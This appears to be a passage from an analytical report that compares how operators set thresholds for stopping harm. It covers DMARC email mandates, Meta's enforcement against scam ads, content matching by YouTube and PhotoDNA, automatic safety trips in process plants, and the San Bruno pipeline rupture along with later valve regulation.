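The early gains came largely from easy cases. MediaPost's *Most Executive Branch Domains Now Employ DMARC* reported, from Agari's figures, that 52% of executive-branch domains were rejecting forgeries some months before the deadline. Of these, 66% were defensive domains, which send no mail and which agencies hold to keep others from using them. Only about 18% of all executive-branch domains were set up to send mail and also rejected forgeries. It is unclear how much of the later gains came from domains where rejection could block legitimate mail.

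### A duty to publish

In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced rules for anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to their users. Google's *Email sender guidelines* required these senders to set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC from 1 February 2024, but accepted a DMARC policy of "p=none". Microsoft adopted similar rules in May 2025. Länge and colleagues note that Microsoft recommends a policy of "reject", and that all three companies recommend reports but do not require them.

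Google had a much stronger sanction than DHS because it could refuse a sender's mail. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says that from November 2025 Gmail increased temporary and permanent rejections of messages that broke its rules. A company could have legitimate mail rejected for having no DMARC policy, even though a policy that blocked nothing would meet that requirement.

Berezin sees a clear increase in publication after the rules took effect, but says that a very large part of the internet stopped at "p=none". The share of publishers enforcing fell by 0.44 percentage points in the 30 days before his July 2026 snapshot. The share can fall without any owner relaxing a policy. If 50,000 of 100,000 publishers enforce and another 20,000 then publish "p=none", the share drops from 50% to 42% though nobody is less protected. Länge and colleagues, who scanned the top 100,000 domains every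 day for eight months, found domains moving towards more effective settings. The rules may well have led some owners to begin a process that ends in blocking, but most publishers have not finished it.

### Comparing the two mandates

According to Agari, about 87% of the federal domains with a DMARC policy were rejecting at the deadline. In Berezin's snapshot, taken more than two years after Google's rules took effect, only 47% of those publishing a policy were enforcing it, even counting quarantine as enforcement. The federal requirement to reject is a likely reason for the difference. A general trend can't account for federal agencies going from under 10% rejecting to well over half in a year, because MediaPost reported during the same year that 67% of Fortune 500 companies had published no DMARC policy. Google's harsher sanction got more owners to publish a policy but gave them no reason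 to enforce it.

The size of the difference is harder to explain. Agencies answer to a government that can order them to act, check their domains and train their staff, and they don't lose sales when a message goes missing. They also own many domains that send no mail. Many of Berezin's million domains never send 5,000 messages a day to Gmail or Yahoo, so Google's rules did not cover them. The compliance counts also leave out the legitimate mail that agencies lost and the forgeries they stopped, so it is unclear whether a one-year deadline did more good than harm.

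A better test would compare the same senders under each duty in turn. Länge and colleagues report that Google and Yahoo describe "p=none" as sufficient in the beginning, which leaves room for a stricter rule later. If either company began to require "quarantine", counting its bulk senders at "none" before and after the change would show how many had stayed there only because the rules allowed it.

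## Scam advertisements on Meta's platforms

Unlike a domain owner, who earns nothing from the forged email it lets through, Meta sells the space in which scam advertisements run on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which it owns. It can therefore lose money even when it correctly stops one. Most of what outsiders know about its decisions comes from internal documents that Reuters described in a series of articles from November 2025. The series won a Pulitzer, and The Pulitzer Prizes reprint much of it. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams".

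In late 2024, Meta's staff projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion. They also estimated that Meta showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which had clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads, and declined to give a newer one. The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026) reports a lower figure from Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, who told a London conference that "real scams" might have brought in 3–4% of revenue in 2024. That would be about $5 billion to $6.6 billion of Meta's $164.5 billion revenue, which is close to the staff's figure for higher-risk ads, so the disagreement is mainly about the other $9 billion or so.

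### Penalty bids below 95%

Meta sells ads by auction, and before the bidding its software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. If the estimate is 95% or more, Meta bans the advertiser. If it is lower but the advertiser still looks like a probable scammer, Meta charges it more to win an auction. Staff called this surcharge a "penalty bid", and in 2024 they described it as a centrepiece of their efforts against scams.

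Suppose an honest shop bids $10 to show its ad a thousand times and a suspected scammer bids $12. If the penalty is $3, the scammer's bid counts as $9 and the shop wins. A scammer who expects to take a lot of money from each victim can raise the bid to $14 and still win, and Meta then earns more than it would have without the penalty. The penalty therefore keeps out scammers with thin margins, but others can pay more and keep advertising.

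Stone said the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests after the launch showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, the penalty did some good and wasn't simply a way to profit from fraud. But Meta still showed ads from advertisers it believed were probably scammers. Users who clicked on one were likely to see more, because Meta's personalisation system treats a click as a sign of interest.

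### Nineteen to one

The formula for the stopping threshold, *C* / (*C* + *L*), shows roughly how Meta weighed its mistakes. *C* is the loss from banning an honest advertiser, and *L* is the loss averted by banning a fraudster. Setting the fraction equal to 0.95 gives *C* = 19*L*, so under this rule a wrong ban is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster in place. If 100 advertisers each had a 90% probability of fraud, Meta would leave about 90 fraudsters in place to avoid banning about 10 honest businesses.

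This inference assumes that the scores are accurate. If only 80 of every 100 advertisers who score 95% are fraudsters, the rule treats a wrong ban as four times as bad as failing to ban a fraudster. The inference also assumes that Meta chose 95% by weighing these two errors. Meta may instead have chosen the number by convention, or to limit the appeals its staff must handle.

The value of *L* also depends on what happens without a ban. Penalty bids already prevent some of the harm, so adding a ban averts less. If a wrong ban and an unhindered fraudster were equally bad, a penalty that halved the fraudster's harm would raise the threshold for a ban from 50% to about 67%. If the fraudster can open a new account the same day, a ban averts even less harm and the threshold rises further. But these reasons alone would justify a 95% threshold only if a ban averted no more than about a nineteenth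 of the harm.

A simpler explanation is that Meta bears most of the cost of a wrong ban and little of the cost of a scam. An honest advertiser that loses its account stops paying Meta. When a scam victim loses money to the scammer, Meta keeps the fee for the ad. The bank in Elkan's example bears the fraud losses itself, so it needs only about a 4% chance of fraud to refuse a $1,000 payment.

### Strikes and the limit on lost revenue

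Meta was also more lenient with large advertisers. According to Reuters, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Part of this difference may be reasonable, because an honest company that runs 100,000 ads will collect 500 strikes if Meta's software wrongly flags one ad in 200. But a fair rule would be based on strikes per ad, and eight fraud flags are a lot for a business that runs only a few ads.

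Four scam campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month. That year a Meta employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Reuters checked five accounts from one of these reports and found two still live more than six months later. Meta took both down after Reuters asked about them.

In the first half of 2025, a separate rule barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. Lost revenue from both scam ads and legitimate ads blocked by mistake counted toward the limit. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

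If the $135 million was a limit on lost revenue, the team had to stop banning advertisers once the losses reached that amount, even if the next advertiser was certainly a fraud. The 95% rule, by contrast, let the team ban every advertiser above the threshold. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from the higher-risk scam ads, and $135 million is about 4% of that. The team could probably have removed more than 4% of these ads, because when Meta removes one bidder it sells the space to the next and loses only the difference between the two prices.

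Staff considered fines for scam ads certain and thought they could reach $1 billion. In November 2024 they wrote that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a celebrity or brand, and that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to act. Stone denied that this was company policy.

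After a meeting with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in October 2024, executives set out to cut the share of the company's revenue that came from advertisements for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods. The targets were to reduce it from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. The executives decided to focus on countries where they feared the company would soon face regulation.

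Stone's main evidence of progress was that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) gives a similar fall of more than 50% in 15 months. User reports are a weak measure of progress, since they can fall because users see fewer scams or because users no longer expect Meta to respond. Users had some reason to doubt that Meta would respond, since its safety staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about scam messages, a category separate from ads.

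Removals are also hard to interpret. Meta (2026) said it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, but an unreported ad may still have reached thousands of people. The total also can't be compared with the 15 billion a day, which counts each time a user sees an ad. A better measure would be the share of ad views that go to scams. Meta publishes such estimates for violent images and nudity, but for scams it gave the number of removals in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and promised fuller data later.

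### The China team

For about six months, Meta enforced its rules much more strictly against advertisers in China. China bans Facebook and Instagram but lets its companies advertise on them to people abroad. In 2024, these companies paid Meta more than $18 billion. Meta staff calculated that 19% of this money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024.

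Meta then asked the team to pause its work. Reuters quotes a document that attributes the request to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on giving new Chinese ad agencies access to its platforms. By mid-2025, banned ads had risen back to about 16% of revenue from China. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. According to Stone, Meta also reimposed the freeze in late 2024 after finding high rates of misconduct among new agencies.

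Closing the team may not have been the only cause of the rise, since scammers adapt and a crackdown can lose its effect. But the fall to 9% shows that Meta could stop far more of these ads than it had been. At 2024 sales, keeping the share at 9% instead of 19% would have cost up to $1.8 billion a year, or about 1.1% of Meta's worldwide revenue. That is about seven times the 0.15% allowed to the vetting team in early 2025, though the actual loss would have been smaller because other ads would have filled some of the space.

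Meta also protected its Chinese partners' ads from automatic removal. It sold most of its ads in China through 11 large agencies. When its software flagged an ad from one of them, the ad stayed up until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Staff called this "mistake prevention". One employee noted that the delay was long enough for scammers "to accomplish their objectives".

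In May 2025, staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of banned ads in a month. Protected accounts were responsible for more than three-quarters of that spending. When asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, one employee said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the monthly spending. Stone said that these numbers were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

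That November, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tested the system by buying ads through agencies listed in Meta's partner directory. The ads promised a return of 10% a week and reached more than 20,000 people. Meta later deleted the directory and said it was reviewing the partner programme.

### Checking who advertises

Banning a fraudster does little good if the same person can return with a new email address. Checking advertisers' identities before their first ad runs makes bans harder to evade, and it doesn't require Meta to judge whether an ad is honest. Meta considered such a check for all advertisers, according to a Reuters article republished by the insurance journal Carrier Management. Staff estimated that it would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could lose Meta up to 4.8% of its revenue, but thought they could introduce it in any country within six weeks. Meta instead took what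 staff called a "reactive only" stance, verifying every advertiser only where the law required it. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and denied that the company had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

Taiwan's regulators told Meta to verify all advertisers or pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. A fine charged per ad raises the cost of each fraudster Meta leaves in place, whereas Meta could treat a single large settlement as a fixed expense. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and the company complied. Meta paid about $590,000 in fines in 2025, for four violations.

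Estimates of how well advertiser verification worked differ. In Meta's own tests, it immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's government reported that investment scams fell by 96% and impersonation by 94%, but over a longer period in which it also scanned ads with its own AI system and opened a portal for reports. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the same ads more often in other countries, and staff acknowledged that this moved the harm to those countries. Counts from one country therefore overstate how much fraud a local rule prevents.

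Meta has since expanded verification voluntarily. Verified advertisers brought in 55% of its revenue in 2024 and 70% in 2025, and in March 2026 Meta set a target of 90% by the end of the year. Asked why the target was not 100%, Meta told The Record that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". It expects the remaining 10% to come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. But 10% of Meta's 2025 revenue of nearly $201 billion is about $20 billion, more than the staff's broadest estimate of income from scams and banned goods.

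A target based on revenue can also be met while many accounts remain unverified, because new and small advertisers spend little. Yet a 2022 analysis by Meta found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026) quotes Meta's policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan as saying in November 2026 that half of Meta's advertisers were verified, but it is unclear whether she meant worldwide. Google, which began moving to universal verification in 2020, reported in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers.

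### Regulators and courts in 2026

The largest financial threat to Meta now comes from the European Union. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) states that Meta lacked measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk and had not given users adequate tools to report the ads. The Commission suggested advertiser verification as one remedy. Stone replied, "We flat out reject this" (Markovic, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*, 2026), and pointed to the 159 million removals.

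Meta can still contest the finding. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion on 2025 revenue. That is far above the $1 billion Meta's staff had expected, and more than Meta earns in a year from the higher-risk scam ads.

Several public authorities in the United States have sued Meta over scam advertisements, including the US Virgin Islands in December 2025 and California's Santa Clara County in May 2026. The county wants the court to stop the practices, impose penalties and make Meta repay losses, according to *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026), a statement from Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann, one of the law firms assisting it. On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue. It also wants Meta to give up its profits from the ads and accept a court-appointed monitor, according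 to Stanciuc's *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (2026). The claims in these lawsuits are allegations and draw heavily on the same documents that Reuters described.

Private plaintiffs have done badly so far. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams on Facebook, ruling that federal securities law barred the state claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reports that in August a judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling" in a case brought by two financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated. MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026) covers another case, in which users asked an appeals court in July to let their suit proceed, arguing that Meta "has the capacity" to keep scammers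 out.

Platforms also have a broader defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law that shields online services from most liability for what other people post. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a judge relied on it in September to dismiss claims against Google over fraudulent apps in its store, though the plaintiffs may amend and try again. Section 230 does not cover federal criminal law or intellectual property, two areas where platforms act automatically on a large scale.

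### Matching copyrighted works and child-abuse images

YouTube's copyright system, Content ID, compares new videos with files supplied by music labels, film studios and other rights holders. It reduces each file to a digital fingerprint, a short summary of its sound or pictures that still matches after small edits. When an upload matches, Content ID claims the video and applies the rights holder's advance choice to block it, track its audience, or leave it up and collect the advertising revenue.

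According to YouTube's copyright transparency reports, rights holders made about 2.2 billion claims through Content ID in 2024, more than 99% of them automatically. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of the claims, and rights holders chose to take the revenue in more than 90% of cases. The low dispute rate doesn't prove that nearly all claims are right, because some uploaders don't bother to object or are afraid to. In the first half of 2021, uploaders disputed about 3.7 million of 722 million claims and won about 60% of the disputes, so at least 2.2 million claims, or about 0.3% of the total, were wrong.

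If a claim against a video is mistaken, redirecting the revenue does much less harm than blocking the video. The video stays online, and if the uploader wins a dispute, YouTube can pay them the money it held during the dispute. If the claim is correct, the revenue compensates the rights holder, whose loss was mostly income. Meta's penalty bids are similarly mild, but Meta keeps the extra money and the scam victim gets nothing.

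Copyright law gave YouTube a strong reason to build Content ID, its system for scanning uploads. A US platform can be liable for damages over its users' copyright infringement unless it promptly removes material when the owner complains and meets certain other conditions. The media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion in 2007, the year Content ID launched. The law did not require YouTube to scan uploads, but scanning was cheaper than handling millions of complaints by hand and reduced the risk of further suits.

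Matching is simpler still for known images of child sexual abuse. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, turns an image into a numerical signature that stays nearly the same after resizing or small changes. Platforms compare the signatures of uploads with those of images that specialists have already examined. The images are illegal whoever posts them, so a correct match needs almost no judgement about context, and the platform can remove the image at once. US law requires platforms to report such material when they find it but does not require them to look for it. Since 2024, the largest platforms have been liable for fines of up to $850,000 for a first failure to report.

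Police have too few investigators to handle the reports of online child sexual exploitation. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for these reports, received about 36 million in 2023. Police still have to find the uploader and protect the child after a platform removes a copy of an image. A 2024 Stanford Internet Observatory study, based on interviews with police, platforms and others, found that officers were overwhelmed and often could not tell which reports were urgent, partly because platforms left out important details. It estimated that only about 5% to 8% of reports led to an arrest. Better image matching would produce more reports for the same number of officers.

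Software that looks for new abuse images makes more serious mistakes because it has to infer what a picture shows. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google had closed the account of a father who photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account.

Most scam ads resemble that harder case. An offer of 80% off designer clothes looks the same whether or not the shop intends to deliver. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23% broke the letter of its rules. But some scams repeat a recognisable element, such as a celebrity's face. Meta uses facial recognition to find ads that misuse celebrities' faces, and in testing this more than doubled the number of such ads it could detect and remove.

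Legal liability could lead Meta to remove advertisers even when its software is uncertain that they are running scams. According to Carrier Management, one internal analysis estimated that possible rules in Europe and Britain making Meta liable for users' scam losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion. That is more than the $7 billion a year it earned worldwide from the higher-risk scam ads. If Meta had to repay victims, it would lose money on many of the advertisers it now leaves in place, so a 95% threshold would be too high even if Meta considered only profit.

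## Automatic shutdown in process plants and on gas pipelines

Meta's users bear most of the cost of the scam ads it leaves up, but when a refinery or chemical works fails to stop a dangerous event, its owner can lose the plant and its staff can die. These sites, which engineers call process plants, routinely have equipment that shuts them down automatically. Long-distance gas pipelines pose similar dangers, but on many, someone still has to drive to a valve and close it by hand.

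### Alarms and automatic trips

Suppose liquid is rising in a tank. At a set level, an alarm sounds in the control room, and an operator has to notice it, work out the cause and close the inlet valve. At a higher level, a safety instrumented system closes the valve automatically. The system has one or more sensors, a logic solver (a dedicated computer or set of relays) that compares their readings with a limit, and a final element, usually a valve, that stops the flow. Engineers call the automatic shutdown a trip. They usually fit the valve with a spring that closes it when it loses power or air pressure, so that a cut cable stops the plant instead of disabling its protection.

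IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in process plants, doesn't require a trip for every hazard. A company has to work out what could go wrong, how often and how badly, and how much risk its other safeguards leave. If that is more than it can tolerate, a safety instrumented system has to remove the excess risk. The standard grades these systems by safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 system may fail between one in 10 and one in 100 of the times it is needed, a SIL 2 system between one in 100 and one in 1,000, and so on up to SIL 4. Suppose a tank would overflow once in ten years without a trip, and the company will tolerate one overflow in 5,000 years. The trip may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which calls for SIL 2.

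The company also has to specify how fast the trip must act, test it at set intervals, and control who may bypass or alter it. It must keep the safety system separate enough from the ordinary controls that one fault is unlikely to disable both, because the danger often starts with a fault in the ordinary controls. Engineers count on much less risk reduction from an alarm than from an automatic trip. They commonly assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly about one time in ten, even with a clear alarm and enough time to act.

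### Two votes out of three

A trip that relies on one sensor inherits all of that sensor's mistakes. Suppose a sensor has a probability *p* = 0.01 of reporting a danger that isn't there, and the same probability of missing one that is. Adding a second sensor reduces one kind of error but nearly doubles the other. With three sensors and a rule that any two can trip the plant, both errors become rare, because the system goes wrong only when at least two sensors do. There are three possible pairs, so the probability that exactly two err is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and the probability that all three err is *p*³. The sum is

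3*p*² − 2*p*³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.0003.

| Arrangement | False stop | Missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

An overseer who adjusts a stopping threshold trades false stops against missed dangers. A plant can reduce both by replacing a single sensor with three that vote, because voting improves the evidence. Technicians can also take one sensor out for testing without stopping the plant.

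The calculation holds only if the sensors err independently, and in practice they often don't. Three identical gauges may all give wrong readings because they share a power supply or a blocked pipe, or because a technician calibrated them all wrongly. If a tenth of each sensor's errors come from causes that affect all three, the system goes wrong with probability 0.001 from shared causes and about 0.00024 from separate ones. The total, about 0.0012, is four times the figure for independent sensors. Adding more sensors of the same kind cannot bring it below 0.001, so designers mix types of sensor and give them separate cables and power supplies. Voting among sensors also doesn't help if a valve has rusted open, so critical systems often have two valves in a row.

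### False trips, bypasses and floods of alarms

A false stop in a process plant, or spurious trip, loses the owner hours or days of production. It can also be dangerous, because restarting a plant involves unusual conditions and a lot of manual work. Some protections have to be off during a restart. For example, a trip that stops a furnace when the flow through it is too low would prevent anyone from starting the flow. Operators therefore have legitimate reasons to bypass a trip temporarily, but they may also be tempted to leave it bypassed if it keeps firing falsely. IEC 61511 requires a company to have a procedure for bypasses and to protect the plant in other ways while a trip is bypassed.

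The 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery shows how badly people can do when they have to do the job of an automatic shutdown system. Lightning had started a fire at the refinery that morning and disrupted other parts of the plant. Operators tried for several hours to keep the catalytic cracking unit running. A valve that their screens showed as open was actually shut, trapping liquid in the unit. The liquid later overfilled a drum on the way to the flare, where the refinery burned off waste gas. The refinery had changed the system for emptying this drum without fully assessing the effects, and the changed system could not remove the liquid fast enough. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people were hurt, none of them seriously.

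HSE found that two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one about every two and a half seconds. Engineers call this an alarm flood. It happens because one disturbance spreads through a plant and pushes many readings past their limits, so most of the alarms are true but few help an operator find the cause. British industry guidance written after the accident suggests that operators can cope with about ten alarms in the ten minutes after an upset. A trip set off by the level in the drum would not have required anyone to interpret the other alarms.

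### San Bruno, 9 September 2010

The operators of a Californian gas pipeline faced a similar flood of alarms in 2010, and they had no automatic valve to shut off the gas. The line, owned by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), broke under a residential street in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The gas caught fire almost at once, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the break to a badly welded section of pipe laid in 1956. Its report, *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011), concludes that the lack of automatic or remote-control valves and PG&E's slow response made the accident worse.

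Morris, Foss and Reiger (2013) reconstruct the evening almost minute by minute in *Opening Brief of the Consumer Protection and Safety Division*. As lawyers for the state regulator's enforcement staff, they were arguing that PG&E had broken safety rules, but their timeline largely agrees with the NTSB's. That afternoon, a crew was replacing backup power supplies at PG&E's terminal in Milpitas, where the pipeline, Line 132, begins. At 5:22 p.m. a short circuit, probably in a wire that someone had jostled, disrupted the terminal's pressure sensors and controls. More than 60 alarms reached the control room in San Francisco within seconds. Valves that should have held the pressure down opened fully, and the screens showed false readings. Three sensors were on that circuit, and all of them could have been wrong at once.

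By 6:11 p.m. the pressure upstream of the weak section had reached 386 pounds per square inch (psi), and the weld failed. According to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* (2010), the line's specified operating limit was 375 psi and PG&E gave its maximum allowable pressure as 400 psi. A trip set at 400 psi would therefore not have prevented the break. Nobody knew how weak the pipe was. After the break, PG&E could still cut off the gas.

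| Time | What PG&E's staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| 6:12 | Pressure at Martin Station, north of the break, falls from 361 to 290 psi |
| 6:15 | An alarm reports 144 psi at Martin Station |
| 6:18 | An off-duty employee reports the fire to PG&E's dispatchers and guesses that a jet has crashed |
| 6:29 | A control-room operator tells a caller that there is a line break in San Bruno |
| 6:35 | A mechanic tells dispatchers that the flames look like gas from a transmission line |
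| 6:55 | The control room tells dispatchers that Line 132 is feeding the fire |
| 7:06 | Two mechanics get approval to close the valves and set off |
| 7:29 | The control room closes valves at Martin Station remotely |
| 7:30 | The mechanics close the valve south of the break |
| 7:46 | The mechanics close the valves north of the break |

Roughly 18 of the 95 minutes went on recognising that a line had broken. Another 37 passed before anyone set off for the valves, and reaching and closing them took 40. One operator later told investigators that he had known within seven minutes that Line 132 had broken. If so, the first stage was shorter and the wait before anyone set off was longer.

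The control room was slow to understand what had happened partly because its staff were still dealing with Milpitas. They did not notice the falling pressure at Martin Station until colleagues at a second control centre pointed it out, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) to PG&E. The software raised an alarm when pressure passed a fixed high or low limit, but it had no alarm for a rapid fall. Line 132 had few pressure sensors, spaced irregularly, so by 6:30 an operator could only narrow the break's location to a 12-mile stretch. Meanwhile dispatchers were passing on reports of a plane crash and a petrol station explosion. As late as 6:55, one operator and a superintendent at the scene agreed that the break was in one of the smaller pipes that serve homes.

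Nobody was in charge of the response, either. Several operators called the same supervisor, not knowing that colleagues already had. Dispatchers first sent one service representative to look at the fire, and he got stuck in traffic. The mechanics who eventually closed the valves had reported for work on their own initiative, and one of them used the television news to work out which valves to close. The NTSB found that by 6:55 nobody had officially sent a crew to shut off the gas.

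The control room in San Francisco could have closed the valves at Martin Station remotely much earlier. At 7:25 an operator said he would prefer to lose as few customers as possible and have the mechanics close the line valves by hand. He closed the station's valves only after a supervisor at the scene asked him to. PG&E thus left a partial means of stopping the gas unused for more than an hour, much as Target had left automatic deletion switched off. Remote valves on either side of the break would have spared the mechanics the drive, and a PG&E manager told investigators that they could have saved about an hour. But someone in the control room would still have had to decide to cut off customers. An automatic valve needs no such decision, and the pressure at Martin Station fell by 62 psi a minute, which the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) to the federal pipeline regulator says was more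 than enough to trip one.

It is less clear how many lives faster valves would have saved. Associated Press' *Explosion Highlights Lax Pipeline Rules* reports, citing coroners' records, that at least five of the eight victims were trying to flee when they died, and that the evidence then available did not show whether different valves would have saved them. The evidence that faster valves would have reduced property damage is stronger, because the burning gas kept firefighters away while the fire spread from house to house. An engineer who analysed the accident for the Associated Press thought the gas-fed fire would probably have gone out in under ten minutes if valves had closed immediately.

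### Four decades of recommendations

By the Associated Press' count, the NTSB had called for better valves eight times since 1969, starting with a propane explosion in Franklin County, Missouri, in 1970. In 1971 it recommended that the Department of Transportation develop standards for shutting down broken pipelines quickly. The department proposed requiring remote valves on some lines but withdrew the proposal. In 1981 it concluded that the valves would do little good because most of the damage comes from the initial blast.

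In 1986, petrol from a broken pipeline in Mounds View, Minnesota, caught fire and killed two people. The operator took an hour and 40 minutes to close a valve. In San Bernardino, California, crews needed 55 minutes to close the valves on a line that broke after a train crash. In Blenheim, New York, propane escaped for 21 hours from a pipeline whose nearest remote valve was 47 miles away. The department studied the question again and reported in 1991 that remote valves offered no significant benefit. The NTSB objected that the study had ignored newer, more reliable equipment and accidents in cities.

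In 1994 a gas pipeline exploded in Edison, New Jersey. The fire burned eight apartment buildings and forced 1,500 people to leave, and the operator took two and a half hours to close its manual valves. The department commissioned another study. The study counted the value of the gas that a faster valve would save but left out deaths and property damage, the main reasons for wanting one. An industry-supported institute estimated the cost at $32,332 a valve and at least $300 million nationwide, and the department decided that the valves weren't worth it. PG&E had told the department that remote valves could improve safety, but two years later it lobbied against them, and one of its engineers wrote that a quick shutdown might give the public "a false sense of security".

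Pipeline companies also worried about false closures. An automatic valve closes when pressure or flow passes a set limit, and a sudden rise in demand can look like a break. Closing a main line by mistake can cut off thousands of homes, and the gas company then has to check appliances and relight pilot lights before service can resume. The NTSB replied that newer valves track the normal swings in pressure, which makes false closures less likely, and can alert the control room in time for an operator to override the closure. With such a valve, the gas at San Bruno would have stopped unless an operator overrode the closure, instead of flowing until somebody decided to stop it.

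In the early 2000s the department left the choice to the companies. Its "integrity management" rules required operators to assess the risks on lines in "high consequence areas", which are near people or sensitive land. A gas operator had to install an automatic or remote valve if it found that this would be an "efficient means" of adding protection, a phrase the rule did not define. The NTSB expected the rule to lead more operators to install the valves, and closed its Edison recommendation as acceptably resolved. After San Bruno it found that this had not happened. PG&E had not considered the valves until state auditors noticed the omission in 2005. The company then wrote a memo that used industry references to conclude that most of the damage occurs in the first 30 seconds and that the valves would have "little or no effect" on safety.

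### The 2022 valve rule

In 2011 Congress told the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the federal regulator, to require automatic or remote valves on new and entirely replaced pipelines where feasible. Congress set a deadline of two years, according to Hall's testimony to a California Senate subcommittee on behalf of the NTSB (*Gas Safety Retrospective*, 2020), but PHMSA took more than ten.

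The rule that PHMSA issued in April 2022 requires rupture mitigation valves on most new and entirely replaced onshore gas and hazardous liquid lines at least 6 inches across. The valves must allow an operator to isolate a break within 30 minutes of identifying it. An operator may use manual valves only if it can meet the same limit and show that automatic or remote ones are technically or economically infeasible. The rule also requires operators to contact emergency call centres immediately, which PG&E had failed to do.

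The 30 minutes begin when the operator identifies the break. If PG&E's control room had identified it at 6:29, the limit would have run out at 6:59, 48 minutes after the explosion. That would have halved the actual delay, but the rule gives extra time to a control room that is slow to understand its alarms. The rule would not have applied at San Bruno at all, because Line 132 was already in the ground, a point Hall made about the proposal in 2020. GPA Midstream (2020), an industry trade group, asked PHMSA to narrow the rule further by limiting the installation requirement to replacements of at least two continuous miles of pipe.

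PHMSA has said it cannot require the valves on older lines, because a federal statute bars it from applying new design, installation or construction standards to existing pipelines. The NTSB thinks PHMSA has the authority anyway, but has asked Congress to remove the doubt by exempting the valves from this restriction.

The changes under way in 2026 concern newer equipment. In April, PHMSA (2026) proposed giving operators more time to get the valves working after a new or replaced section goes into service. PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Valves Get Extra Breather Time* (2026) reports that the limit would rise from 14 days to 90. Another proposal would let operators of hazardous liquid lines inspect valves less often than the current twice a year. PolicyRisk's *Valve Checks Get Looser* reports PHMSA's estimate that this would save the industry $377,147 a year, which is a small saving given that a valve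 may sit unused for decades and then has to work. Congress could address older lines in its next pipeline safety law. Picon's *Committee approves bipartisan pipeline safety bill* (2026) reports that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a bill in July, opening the way to negotiations with the Senate.

### The case against refitting every older line

Congress had already asked for independent advice about existing pipelines. In the resulting study, the National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024), nine of the ten experts on the committee advised against a general requirement to install rupture mitigation valves on existing lines in high consequence areas.

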